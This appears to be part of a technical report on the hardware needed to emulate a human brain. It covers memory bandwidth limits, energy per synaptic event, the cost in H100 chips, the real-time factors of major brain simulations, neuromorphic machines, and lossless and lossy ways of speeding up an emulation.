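A processor can do arithmetic only on data it has fetched from memory, and fetching has sped up much more slowly than arithmetic. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. Over the past two decades, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while the rate at which memory can deliver data has grown 1.6-fold and the rate at which chips can exchange data 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, that works out at about 59,000-fold for processing, 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for the links between chips.

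Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. El Capitan can do about 42,400 times as much arithmetic per second as Japan's Earth Simulator could in 2004, but it has only 540 times as much memory.

For each synapse a simulated spike reaches, the processor fetches a few bytes, does a couple of operations, and then needs data for another neuron that is probably somewhere else in memory. Training an AI model takes less memory traffic per operation, because it consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and the processor can reuse each number many times once it has fetched it.

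Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022 that analysts often use as a unit of computing power, can do about 67 trillion general-purpose operations a second and read about 3 trillion bytes a second from memory. It therefore has to do more than 20 operations on every byte to use its full arithmetic capacity. The time-driven synapses with pools need 8×10¹⁸ operations a second, which about 120,000 H100s could do. But at eight bytes per synapse, the chips would also have to read 8×10¹⁸ bytes a second, which would take about 2.7 million H100s and leave more than 95% of their arithmetic capacity idle.

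Event-driven updates remove most of this traffic. Memory usually delivers data in blocks of around 64 bytes, so 100 trillion events a second would require moving about 6.4×10¹⁵ bytes a second. About 2,000 H100s could manage that if their memory ran at full speed. Scattered reads may reach only a tenth of that speed, which would raise the number to about 20,000.

Supercomputer rankings show the same gap. The usual test, Linpack, solves a dense set of equations, which suits modern processors. A second test, HPCG, solves a sparse set, so the processor spends much of its time fetching scattered numbers, as it would in a brain simulation. LineShine, currently the world's fastest supercomputer, reached 2.198 exaflops on Linpack but only 22 petaflops on HPCG, a hundredth as much (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). El Capitan's current scores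 are 1.809 exaflops and 17.41 petaflops (Ma, *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, 2026).

Feng and colleagues' brain simulation performed much like the HPCG benchmark, sustaining 24.44 petaflops, or roughly 1% of the hardware's theoretical peak of about 2.2 exaflops. At 1% of its Linpack speed, El Capitan would be 8 to 30 times too slow for the detailed event-driven model. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the Hodgkin-Huxley equations require a lot of arithmetic on little data and should run more efficiently than the synapse calculations.

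The links between chips also limit speed. In the LineShine simulation, messages carrying spikes between parts of the machine averaged only 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only when messages are several kilobytes long, so sending these one at a time would use about 4% of the available capacity. Feng and colleagues therefore bundled messages going the same way. The operation counts above exclude this communication, which is one reason actual simulations have run much more slowly than the counts suggest.

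### The electricity bill

The number of operations is a poor guide to power use because moving data also takes energy. Neuroscientists therefore measure energy per synaptic event, which is the electricity a machine uses during a simulation divided by the number of times a spike reaches a synapse.

*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects such measurements for a widely used test model of the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortex, with about 100,000 point neurons. Ten seconds of the model's activity contain about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events. The table lists some of the results, with the power that simulating a whole human brain would need at the same efficiency, assuming 100 trillion synaptic events a second.

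| Hardware | Year | Nanojoules per event | Power for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 servers with Intel processors | 2018 | 9,941 | 994 megawatts |
| One Nvidia V100 graphics processor | 2018 | 470 | 47 megawatts |
| One server with AMD processors | 2022 | 330 | 33 megawatts |
| One Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics processor | 2023 | 74 | 7.4 megawatts |
| 35 boards of reprogrammable chips | 2023 | 48 | 4.8 megawatts |
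| Living brain | | 0.000019 to 0.00076 | 2 to 76 watts |

The best result, 48 nanojoules, implies 4.8 megawatts, about 240,000 times the 20 watts a brain uses. The 2018 servers would have needed the output of a large nuclear reactor.

An emulation could well need more than 4.8 megawatts. The test circuit fits on a few dozen boards, but a whole brain would need many thousands, and more of the energy would go to carrying spikes between them. The test model also has no plasticity. Senk and colleagues point out that a simulator can reproduce the model's activity even if it replaces the individual synaptic strengths with one average for each group of neurons. An emulation of a particular person would have to keep the individual strengths.

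Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and spikes, seem to need much less energy. *SpikeBill* (2026), which models the energy use of machines made of many such chips, assumes that a synaptic event takes about 23 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), 2,000 times less than the best measured value. At that rate, the synaptic events of a whole brain would need only 2.3 kilowatts. But *SpikeBill* also assumes 33 picojoules for each update of a neuron, which adds about 29 kilowatts for 86 billion neurons updated 10,000 times a second. The energy for sending a spike from one chip to another is not public, and the model's highest value for it is 100 times its lowest.

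Figures like these also leave out the power a chip draws whether or not spikes arrive. According to *Full Feature Spiking Neural Network Simulation on Micro-Controllers for Neuromorphic Applications* (2026), Intel's Loihi chip uses 23.6 picojoules per spike but has about one watt of overhead. It would have to process more than 40 billion spikes a second to use as much energy on them as on overhead.

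Hala Point, an Intel system with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, has room for 128 billion synapses. If each synapse received one spike a second, the synaptic events would take about 3 watts at 23.6 picojoules each. A watt of overhead per chip would raise the total to over a kilowatt, or about 9 nanojoules per event. Senk and colleagues project about 10 nanojoules per event for future reprogrammable chips, which would bring a whole brain down to about one megawatt.

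### The price of running one person

Memory is likely to determine the size of a machine that runs an event-driven emulation on AI chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing 100 trillion synapses takes 10,000 chips at eight bytes per synapse and 40,000 at 32 bytes. The detailed model needs at most 5×10¹⁷ general-purpose operations a second, and 10,000 chips provide about 7×10¹⁷. That leaves little to spare if communication between the chips is poor.

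If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, running one person's mind would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or about $175 million to $700 million a year. Electricity would be a small part of this. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 4.8 megawatts would cost about $4.2 million a year, compared with about $18 for a living brain's 20 watts.

This is expensive for a person but small compared with the AI industry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Colossus 2* that the data centre of that name, one of the largest for AI, has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. That would be enough for roughly 37 to 147 emulations if the site has about the same ratio of memory to computing power as an H100. According to Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, the largest sites together have the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, around 27% of the world's AI computing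 power. On that basis, all the world's AI chips could run about 1,100 to 4,400 emulations.

These estimates cover only running the emulation. Engineers would first have to fit the model to measurements of the person's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much computation that would take.

### Why published estimates differ

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain in real time would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how much detail an emulation needs. The low end is for a model that represents populations of neurons instead of individual cells, and the high end is for one that tracks how protein complexes are distributed inside each cell. The roadmap's figure for a network of spiking neurons was about 10¹⁸, close to the time-driven total for point neurons.

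Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing requirements for two cases, one with point neurons and one with five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses that tire and recover. Neither case includes long-term plasticity, neuromodulation or glia, and they do not present the more detailed one as an upper limit. They concluded that a time-driven emulation would need a cluster on the scale of Colossus, which then had 100,000 H100 GPUs and a theoretical speed of over 100 exaflops.

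That comparison overstates what the hardware can do. Most of an H100's advertised speed comes from circuits that only multiply dense tables of numbers, and a brain simulation can make little use of them. In general-purpose arithmetic, 100,000 H100s reach about 7 exaflops, slightly less than the 8 exaflops that the detailed time-driven model needs, and their memory would slow them down much further. An event-driven version could fit on the same cluster, so the conclusion may hold for that kind of program instead.

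A much lower number often appears in discussions of brains and computers. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does, given the right software. His estimate is for matching the brain's abilities by any method. In the terms used for brain models, this is the computing power needed for a simulation, which would not have to reproduce any particular person's synapses.

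The figure therefore does not show that a particular person could run on a machine of that size. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a program could update each of 100 trillion synapses at most ten times a second, with one operation per update and none left for the neurons. Fitting an emulation within that limit would mean replacing many of the person's neurons and synapses with procedures that need less computation, and Carlsmith's estimate gives no reason to expect that the person's memories would survive the replacement.

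## How fast the largest brain simulations run

A few existing supercomputers could run a brain of point neurons in real time if operations per second were the only limit, but the fastest simulation of 86 billion neurons with a published speed runs 65 times slower than the brain. Simulations of small pieces of cortex are much faster, and one now runs 20 times faster than the tissue it represents.

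Neuroscientists measure speed with the real-time factor, *q*:

$$q = \frac{T_{\text{wall}}}{T_{\text{model}}}$$

The factor *q* is *T*_wall, the time that passes on an ordinary clock, divided by *T*_model, the amount of brain time simulated in that period. If a computer takes 30 seconds to simulate 10 seconds of brain activity, *q* is 3. A simulation with a *q* of 1 keeps pace with the brain, and one with a *q* of 0.05 runs 20 times faster. Researchers usually start timing after the program has built the network in memory and the activity has settled, so published values of *q* usually exclude the time these steps take.

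The factor is also an average, so a program can have a factor of 1 and still fall behind when many neurons fire at once, then catch up when they go quiet. Most research can tolerate that, but a person talking to an emulation would notice the pauses, and a robot body it controlled might fall over during one. An emulation would therefore need to finish nearly every time step on schedule, which engineers call hard real time.

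### The race on one square millimetre of cortex

Most speed comparisons use the cortical test model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014, which was also used in the energy measurements above. It contains 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in four layers, with about 300 million synapses between them. Senk and colleagues round these figures up to on the order of 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. A constant current or a stream of random spikes replaces input from the rest of the brain.

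Earlier modellers shrank their networks to fit their computers. This left each neuron with too few synapses, which changes how a network behaves. The 2014 model was large enough to give each neuron a realistic number of synapses. A valid simulation must reproduce the model's firing rates, the irregularity of its spikes and the correlations between neurons. It does not have to match the reference run spike for spike, because the network is chaotic.

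At first, one second of the model's activity took several minutes to compute. By 2018, twelve servers could compute it in 2.5 seconds and a single graphics processor in 1.8. The SpiNNaker machine took 20 seconds that year. Engineers at the University of Manchester had designed it to run spiking networks in real time on many slow, low-power processor cores with time steps of one millisecond, but the cortical model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds to behave correctly.

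A year later SpiNNaker reached a real-time factor of exactly 1. The engineers spread the processing of incoming spikes over more cores. They also changed the neurons' starting voltages, because too many neurons had begun above threshold and fired together, making the first step finish late. The machine then computed every 0.1-millisecond step within 0.1 milliseconds, and the engineers kept it running for 12 hours. This is the clearest demonstration of hard real time for a realistic piece of cortex.

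Other hardware soon overtook it. A graphics processor reached 0.7 in 2021, two ordinary servers reached 0.53 in 2022, and a gaming graphics card reached 0.27 in 2023. Also in 2023, a German team reached 0.05 with 35 boards of FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a single task.

That record appears to stand. Lindqvist and Podobas (2024), in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, ran the model 25% faster than real time on one FPGA. Al Hafiz and Podobas (2026), in *NeuroRing*, reached a real-time factor of 0.83 on two chips, with a design that engineers can extend by adding more. None of the earlier FPGA results they list beats 0.05. Recent work has mostly focused on using less hardware and energy.

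### Inside one time step

The model produces roughly 25 spikes in each 0.1-millisecond step, and each spike goes to 3,873 synapses on average. In every step the computer must therefore update 77,169 neurons, pass on those spikes and make about 96,000 small additions. The 35 boards do this in 5 microseconds (millionths of a second).

A typical simulator divides each step into three phases. In the first, each processor updates the voltages of its own neurons and records which ones spiked. Parallel hardware does this well because every neuron needs the same arithmetic and its data sit close together in memory.

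In the second phase, each processor sends its spikes to the others. A neuron's targets may be spread over thousands of processors, and only a few neurons fire in any one step, so the processors exchange many small messages whose destinations keep changing. In the LineShine simulation of 100 trillion synapses, each of the 294,912 running processes had to reach about 19,000 others on average. Some messages were empty, and the largest was over 53,000 bytes. Processors that handle busy brain regions take longer. Neurons cannot safely move on until every spike that could affect them has arrived (Feng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *OACM*), so the slowest processor tends to hold up the rest.

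In the third phase, the receiving processor looks up the synapses of each neuron that spiked and adds their strengths to the inputs of the target neurons. Because of the memory wall, the processor spends most of this phase waiting for data. If two threads (parallel streams of work on one processor) add to the same neuron's input at the same moment, one addition can overwrite the other. To prevent this, programmers can make threads take turns, which is slower, or give each thread its own group of neurons to write to, as the LineShine team did.

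A graphics processor has a further delay. The main processor has to start, or "launch", each small program that runs on it, and on one Nvidia machine each launch took at least 2.5 microseconds. GeNN, the software behind several of the fastest results, launches four programs per step when it runs the cortical model. There are 10,000 steps in a second of brain time, so the launches alone take

$$4 \times 2.5\ \mu\text{s} \times 10{,}000 = 0.1\ \text{s}$$

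Even if computing the neurons took no time, the simulation could not run more than ten times faster than the brain. The gaming card's 0.27 is within a factor of three of that limit. The reprogrammable chips avoid the limit because their circuits run continuously, without waiting for a launch.

Networks impose a similar limit. To run 100 times faster than the brain, a computer would have to finish each simulation step in one microsecond. Senk and colleagues put the delay of an older supercomputer network at 5 microseconds per message and that of a modern one at about 0.5. They doubt that ordinary processors will reach even ten times real time without better algorithms, but think FPGAs made with newer manufacturing methods could reach 100 times.

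None of this rules out a real-time emulation. To run in real time, a simulation must finish each step in 100 microseconds, and the four launches would take only a tenth of that. The largest models are slow because they have to move and deliver so many spikes.

### Why size slows a simulation down

Ideally, a model twice as large would run at the same speed on twice as many processors. But in the brain, the connections between regions grow along with the regions, and a simulation has to send the signals they carry between machines.

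Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated 32 vision-related areas of a macaque monkey's cortex. They modelled one square millimetre of each area and connected these patches into a network of 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. Each area ran on its own Nvidia V100 graphics processor, whose memory could not hold two areas. On average, the simulation ran 15 times slower than real time (a real-time factor of 15). The standard deviation of this factor was 1.7, mainly because of fluctuations in the model's own activity.

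In 2018 a single V100 took 1.8 seconds to simulate one second of the one-millimetre model. A monkey area has about 1.7 times as many neurons and 2.5 times as many synapses, and the two teams used different software, but these differences probably do not explain an eightfold slowdown. Golosio and colleagues say the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons is exchanging spikes between machines. They also expect JUPITER, a new supercomputer in Germany, to have enough memory to hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They based this projection partly on a test in which four processors built their share of a much larger network without running it.

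A simulation can have many neurons and still run fast. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compares earlier large runs, including a 2019 simulation of a cat-sized cerebellum with a billion neurons, which took 0.78 seconds per second of brain time. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds about 80% of a human's neurons, but they have only about 85 synapses each and a very regular layout. A cortex-like network of 6 billion neurons, with about 4,000 synapses each, took 322 seconds per second of brain time on 63,504 nodes of Japan's K computer. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the cerebellum model used steps of 1 millisecond and the cortical one used steps of 0.1 milliseconds, but most of the difference probably comes from the synapses.

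*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail on the Fudan University model, which has 47.8 trillion synapses and which Schons put at 1/120th of the brain's speed. Simulating one second of brain time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second and 118.8 seconds at 30. Schons's figure matches the run at 30, a rate far above the brain's normal average, so 1/65th is a fairer estimate of the model's speed. Running time less than doubled when the number of spikes more than quadrupled, which suggests that much of the computation does not depend on spikes.

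The figure of 65 overstates the simulation's performance because the model has too few synapses per neuron. The team also advanced the model in steps of one millisecond. After one second of brain time, the voltages differed by about 5% from those computed with much finer steps, and the error grew in longer runs. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds would have required ten times as many updates.

### A mouse cortex with branching neurons

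The largest simulation with detailed neurons models the whole mouse cortex. A Japanese and American team ran it in 2025 on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), it has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected brain regions. Each neuron is a compartment model with hundreds of segments. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire (2025) that simulating one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds. Detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than the brain, even when they are much smaller.

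Reaching this speed required most of Fugaku, one of the world's fastest computers. Feng and colleagues report using 145,728 nodes, which works out to about 60 neurons per node, or between one and two per processor core. Adding cores would probably not make the simulation much faster, because the next step would be to split single neurons between them. The simulation performed an estimated 7.31 quadrillion operations a second, less than 2% of Fugaku's benchmark speed.

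Even at this level of detail, the model simplifies the cells. It is a "perisomatic" model, according to the *Publication* page of Neulite, the project that made the simulator. Models of this type put the channels that produce spikes in the cell body and treat the branches as passive cables. They would probably miss much of the amplification within dendrites that makes a large cortical neuron hard to imitate.

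Arkhipov thinks a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. The human cortex alone has about 21 billion neurons, more than 2,000 times as many as the mouse model. Arkhipov also said that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

### CerebroSim, a model with 100 trillion synapses

CerebroSim, the LineShine simulation that Feng and colleagues described in September 2026, has about twice as many synapses as the Fudan model. Its full-scale run used 18,432 nodes with 11.2 million processor cores and sustained 24.44 petaflops.

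To test how well the simulation scaled, the team first enlarged the model along with the machine, from 144 nodes to 18,432. At full size it ran at 91% of the speed that perfect scaling would give, or 77% including startup and finishing time. They then kept the whole-brain model the same size and quadrupled the number of nodes from 4,608 to 18,432, which made the simulation about 3.8 times faster.

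A simulation of half a brain gained less from added hardware, running only about 5.7 times faster when the number of nodes rose eightfold, from 2,304 to 18,432. With fewer neurons to simulate, each processor finishes its arithmetic sooner and then has to wait for messages from the others. A whole-brain simulation would presumably run into the same delay on a much larger machine.

Feng and colleagues report that the computation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds in the first set of tests, but they do not state how much brain time it simulated, so CerebroSim has no published real-time factor. The 24.44 petaflops figure is not enough to calculate one, because a program can perform many operations a second and still simulate the brain slowly if each second of brain activity needs a lot of them. CerebroSim has more synapses than the Fudan model, but these figures do not show that it is faster.

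### How axon delays give the computer time

A spike takes time to travel down an axon, and a simulator can use that time to deliver it. In the one-millimetre model, Lindqvist and Podobas list an average delay of 1.5 milliseconds for connections from excitatory neurons and 0.75 milliseconds for connections from inhibitory ones. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the simulator therefore has 7 to 15 steps to deliver a typical spike before it takes effect.

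If a spike from one machine takes at least a millisecond of simulated time to affect a neuron on another, and the simulation runs in 0.1-millisecond steps, the two machines need to exchange spikes only once every ten steps, in one larger message instead of ten small ones. Both can keep computing while the message travels, and the result is exactly the same as if they had exchanged spikes at every step.

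In CerebroSim the spike delays range from 1 to 354 steps and average 75.7. The program first sends the spikes that must leave immediately, then sends those due later while the processors compute the neurons. The receiving process holds each spike until the correct step. The simulation ran 59% to 262% faster this way than with standard communication, in which every process received all the spikes and discarded the ones it did not need.

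Most biological details slow a simulation, but delays help speed it up. The Fudan model left out delays, so it lost this advantage and some accuracy.

Delays cannot remove all the waiting, because some delays last only one step. Feng, Zeng and colleagues tried letting processors continue without waiting for the others. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neuron to its earlier state and recalculates from there. On a model of several areas of a marmoset's brain, this method was up to 1.4 times faster than the simulator they started from.

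The table lists the simulations in this section for which both the model's size and the hardware are known. The first three and the last use point neurons, and the mouse model uses multi-compartment neurons.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square millimetre of cortex (2023) | 77,169 | 0.3 billion | 35 FPGA boards | 0.05 |
| Macaque visual areas | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 32 graphics processors | 15 |
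| Fudan human-scale model | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex | almost 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku supercomputer | up to 32 |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 LineShine nodes | not published |

### What neuromorphic machines have run

Neuromorphic machines might avoid some of these limits, since they are built around spikes. Manufacturers often describe them by how many neurons they could hold, which can be far more than anyone has run on them in a realistic model.

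The largest SpiNNaker machine has more than a million cores, and its designers aimed to simulate a billion neurons. In the 2019 test, the one-millimetre model used 12 boards with 10,368 cores, or about 7 neurons per core. At that density, a million cores would hold about 100 copies of the model, or 7.7 million neurons, fewer than a mouse's cortex has. The designers had assumed longer time steps and simpler networks when they set their target.

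SpiNNaker 2 uses newer chips, and Senk and colleagues expect it to fit about ten times as much into the same area and to be about ten times as energy-efficient. If all the extra space went to neurons, a machine with the same total chip area could hold around 77 million, slightly more than a mouse brain has. They did not run the cortical model on SpiNNaker 2 for their comparison.

Intel rates Hala Point at 1.15 billion neurons, but its 128 billion synapses would allow only about 110 per neuron. With as many synapses per neuron as the cortical model, it could hold about 33 million neurons. Storing the 100 trillion synapses of a human brain would take nearly 800 of these machines, not counting the connections between them. Senk and colleagues list no result for this machine either.

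BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, has a physical circuit for each neuron, in which a real voltage rises and falls as it would in a cell. It runs at a factor of 0.0001, or 10,000 times faster than the brain.

However, the model it ran at that speed was a reduced version of the cortical circuit. One silicon wafer has about 196,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses, roughly a seventh of the synapses the full circuit needs. The engineers had to combine several neuron circuits into each model neuron to give it enough inputs, which left room for fewer neurons. They also had to replace the model's synapses with a type the hardware could reproduce. Because of these changes, Senk and colleagues left the result out of their comparison. The result shows that physical circuits can run extremely fast, but emulating a person this way would need vast numbers of wafers exchanging spikes at 10,000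 times the natural rate.

### Whose brain the simulations contain

None of these simulations reproduces the wiring of a particular animal or person. The mouse model combines the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections, and the one-millimetre circuit has randomly assigned synapses based on measured averages.

The Fudan model comes closest to representing a particular person, because the team based it on MRI scans of one of the researchers. They divided the brain into cubes three millimetres across, which contain about 834,000 neurons on average in the cortex. They used the scans to help set how many neurons each cube should have and how strongly it should connect to other cubes. The program then drew the individual synapses at random, so they would not hold the researcher's memories, and different random numbers would produce a different set.

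The model did reproduce some of his brain activity. At rest, its simulated blood-flow signals had a correlation of 0.93 with the scanner's. But the team had adjusted the strength of the synapses as they went along to make the model follow the recording. They did this in a version with only 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, and found that larger networks drawn from the same settings gave very similar signals. A close match to a brain scan is therefore little evidence that the synapses are right, since a model with a fraction of them can match it too.

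The team also tested the model on a task in which one of the researchers rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. They fitted activity in the model's visual input area to his scans and let it spread through the rest of the model. The model's activity correlated with his scans at an average of 0.53 across the whole brain and at 0.35 in the brainstem. Ratings predicted from the model's activity correlated with his real ones at 0.575. This is better than chance, but large-scale anatomy and the signal the team fed in could account for it without any information about his individual synapses.

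### Learning at scale

The synapses in the Fudan model, CerebroSim and the mouse cortex model also never change. Feng and colleagues say that biologists do not yet know enough to set the rules of plasticity for a whole brain. Senk and colleagues say that slow processes such as learning make any model more demanding to simulate, and that researchers still cannot study them in networks much larger than the one-millimetre circuit.

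Modha (2007) reported that a team at IBM had simulated 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each, whose strength changed according to the timing of spikes. Simulating one second of brain activity took ten seconds on a supercomputer with 4,096 processors, with neurons firing once per second on average and time steps of one millisecond. The result shows that a computer can update about 50 billion changing synapses reasonably quickly, but because the wiring was artificial, it does not show that the network learned anything a mouse would.

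Learning also takes a long time to simulate because many of the changes involved unfold over minutes or hours. At the Fudan model's best speed, one hour of brain time would take 65 hours to compute, plus the time needed to compute changes to the synapses. The 35 FPGA boards could simulate an hour of the one-millimetre circuit in three minutes, but they do not yet support plasticity, so their record is for a circuit that cannot learn.

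## How an emulation could be optimised to run faster

Methods for speeding up an emulation differ mainly in how much of the model they preserve. The most conservative keep every state and rule and change only how the computer processes them. The most drastic replace the simulated neurons with a program trained to respond as the person would.

Suppose an emulation contains a large cortical neuron with 1,000 compartments and 10,000 synapses. Each compartment has a voltage and three numbers that track how far its ion channels are open, so the cell's electrical state takes 4,000 numbers. Each synapse has a position on the dendritic tree, a strength, a delay, a level of remaining transmitter and a trace of recent activity that governs how it learns. That adds 50,000 numbers, which probably include whatever this neuron contributes to the person's memories.

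### The same model on a different machine

Engineers can rewrite a program for a new processor without altering the model's equations or data, so the neuron keeps all 54,000 numbers. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) moved Shiu and colleagues' fly-brain model from Brian 2, a widely used simulator, to STACS, which splits the work among several processes. Computing one second of the sugar-tasting experiment took 4.42 seconds in Brian 2 and 2.66 seconds in STACS. The team ran each version ten times and found that the neurons' average firing rates matched.

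Two machines running the same emulation on identical input would probably not produce exactly the same spikes. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In the standard 64-bit format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, and adding them from right to left gives 0.6. A parallel machine may add a neuron's inputs in a different order each time, and in a chaotic network even a difference in the sixteenth digit eventually changes which neurons fire. Storing the inputs as whole numbers avoids this, because whole-number sums are the same in any order.

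Small differences in how machines update neurons are more worrying than rounding errors. *Neuromorphic intermediate representation* describes a common format for moving spiking networks between simulators and neuromorphic chips. The same network behaved differently across platforms, partly because they reset a neuron's voltage at slightly different moments after a spike or divided time differently. If a new machine delayed every reset by one step of 0.1 milliseconds, a neuron that used to fire every 10 milliseconds would fire every 10.1, and its rate would fall by about 1%. This error would always go in the same direction, whereas rounding errors mostly cancel out over time.

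### Skipping work that changes nothing

Event-driven updating is lossless when modellers can solve the equations exactly. For the point neuron in the fly models, the voltage at a time *s* after the last input is

$$v(s) = v_0 + \big(v(0) - v_0\big)e^{-s/\tau_m} + g\,\frac{\tau_g}{\tau_m - \tau_g}\left(e^{-s/\tau_m} - e^{-s/\tau_g}\right)$$

Here *g* is the input just after it arrives, and τ_g is the 5 milliseconds over which it fades. The program can jump to the next event, as long as it checks whether the voltage crosses the threshold before then. This is more accurate than taking many small steps.

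The Hodgkin-Huxley equations have no such solution, but jumping would not help the example neuron much anyway. If each of its 10,000 synapses receives one spike a second, the neuron receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, which is as often as the program would have updated it without jumping.

The speed a machine gains from quiet neurons therefore depends on how rarely they fire. Wang and colleagues also ran the fly model on Intel's Loihi 2 chips. When every neuron fired at random 0.5 times a second, the chips were 54 times faster than Brian 2, but at 40 spikes a second they were only 2.4 times faster. They ran the model in real time at 5 spikes a second but not at 10.

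Sending spikes early, as CerebroSim does, is also lossless, since each spike still takes effect at the step the model specifies. Feng and colleagues measured a gain of 59% to 262%, but part of it comes from not sending spikes where they are not needed. Their program also limits how many early spikes are in transit, so that they do not delay urgent ones.

Programmers also save time by storing answers instead of recalculating them. Over one step of 0.1 milliseconds, the leak in the point-neuron equation always multiplies the distance from the resting voltage by about 0.995, so the program can calculate that number once and reuse it. In a Hodgkin-Huxley compartment, the speed at which each channel opens or closes depends only on the voltage. A simulator can tabulate those speeds in advance and look them up, with a small error for voltages between entries. This method does not work for a whole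 neuron, because each of its 10,000 synapses either receives a spike or does not in any one step. That allows about 10³⁰¹⁰ different inputs, and the response also depends on the cell's state.

An emulation could also run faster by merging duplicate synapses. A fly neuron often makes several synapses on the same partner. In a point-neuron model these all act alike, so one connection with their combined strength can replace them. This reduces the fly brain's 50 million synapses to about 15 million connections without changing what the model computes. Merging could change the result for the example neuron, because two synapses from the same source may sit on different branches and interact with different neighbours.

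Wang and colleagues merged further to fit the model onto Loihi 2, where each core has only 128 kilobytes for synapses. One neuron in the fly brain receives 10,356 connections. All of them have the same delay and many have the same strength, so the chip can store one entry for each distinct strength and let every source of that strength share it. No neuron then needed more than 165 entries, and the whole brain fitted on 12 chips, although the cores had to send more messages. Sharing works while the synapses stay fixed, but if learning changed one synapse, it would also change every synapse that shared its entry, so an emulation with plasticity could not use this method.

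Compilers, the programs that translate code for a particular processor, also delete code that can never run. Proving that any part of a brain will stay idle forever would be hard, but much of it is idle in any given test. In the sugar experiment, only about 400 of the fly model's 138,000 neurons (0.3%) fired. An engineer could delete the rest and get the same result, but the smaller model would no longer see, smell or walk. Similarly, an engineer who watched a human emulation for a month and deleted every pathway it had not used might remove a language the person last spoke in childhood. Philosophers disagree about whether parts that never fire can matter to experience, but deleting them would clearly limit what the person could do later.

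### Rounding and pruning the synapses

Lossy methods discard some of the model's numerical information, and the synapses are an obvious target because they fill most of the memory. In *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight resolution*, Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2021) tested how coarsely a program can store synaptic strengths. They used the one-square-millimetre cortical model, in which the strengths within each group of synapses follow a bell curve.

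Their simplest method took a range of five standard deviations on either side of the average, divided it into equal bins and rounded each strength to the middle of its bin. With two bins, every strength becomes either 2.5 standard deviations above the average or 2.5 below it, which makes the strengths 2.5 times as spread out as the originals. In a version of the model where all neurons of a type have the same number of inputs, the firing rates spread out too. When the team instead placed the two values one standard deviation above and below the average, the model's statistics were preserved, so one bit per synapse was enough as long as the rounding kept both the average and the spread the same.

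Wang and colleagues ran their fly model on Loihi 2, storing each connection's strength in nine bits, which allows whole numbers from −256 to 255. The fly's actual strengths run from −2,405 to 1,897 on the same scale, so they capped the 1,091 connections outside the range, 0.007% of the total. They also simplified the way artificial taste signals enter the sugar neurons. Simulating one second of brain time then took 54 milliseconds, 82 times faster than Brian 2. With steps of 1 millisecond instead of 0.1, it took 12 milliseconds, 356 times faster than Brian 2. These gains come from the new hardware, the merged synapses and the approximations together.

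Most neurons kept their firing rates, but some did not. The team found out why by adding one approximation at a time to the version on an ordinary computer. The simplified input made a cluster of very active neurons fire less. The capped strengths made another set fire more, perhaps because some of the capped connections were inhibitory. Changing seven connections in every 100,000 shifted the activity of identifiable neurons, even in an experiment where only a few hundred neurons were active.

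Low precision is riskier for a model that learns. Suppose a synapse can have only whole-number strengths and an experience should raise its strength by 0.3. Ordinary rounding returns it to its old strength every time, however often the experience recurs. A program can instead round up at random 30% of the time, which gives the right change on average, and Dasbach and colleagues cite promising results with such methods. Each synapse would still end up with a somewhat different strength than it would have had without rounding.

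Pruning deletes connections altogether, which saves memory and reduces the number of synaptic events. There is little direct evidence about its effects on a connectome. In one layout for Loihi 2, which needed 20 chips, Wang and colleagues limited every neuron to 4,096 incoming connections by keeping a sample of them and rescaling their strengths. The fly neuron with the most inputs lost 60% of them. The team ran its comparisons on the unpruned version, so the effect of pruning on the fly's behaviour is unknown. The odour-learning fly model also leaves out weak connections, but its makers changed other things at the same time, so the effect of pruning can't be separated from the rest.

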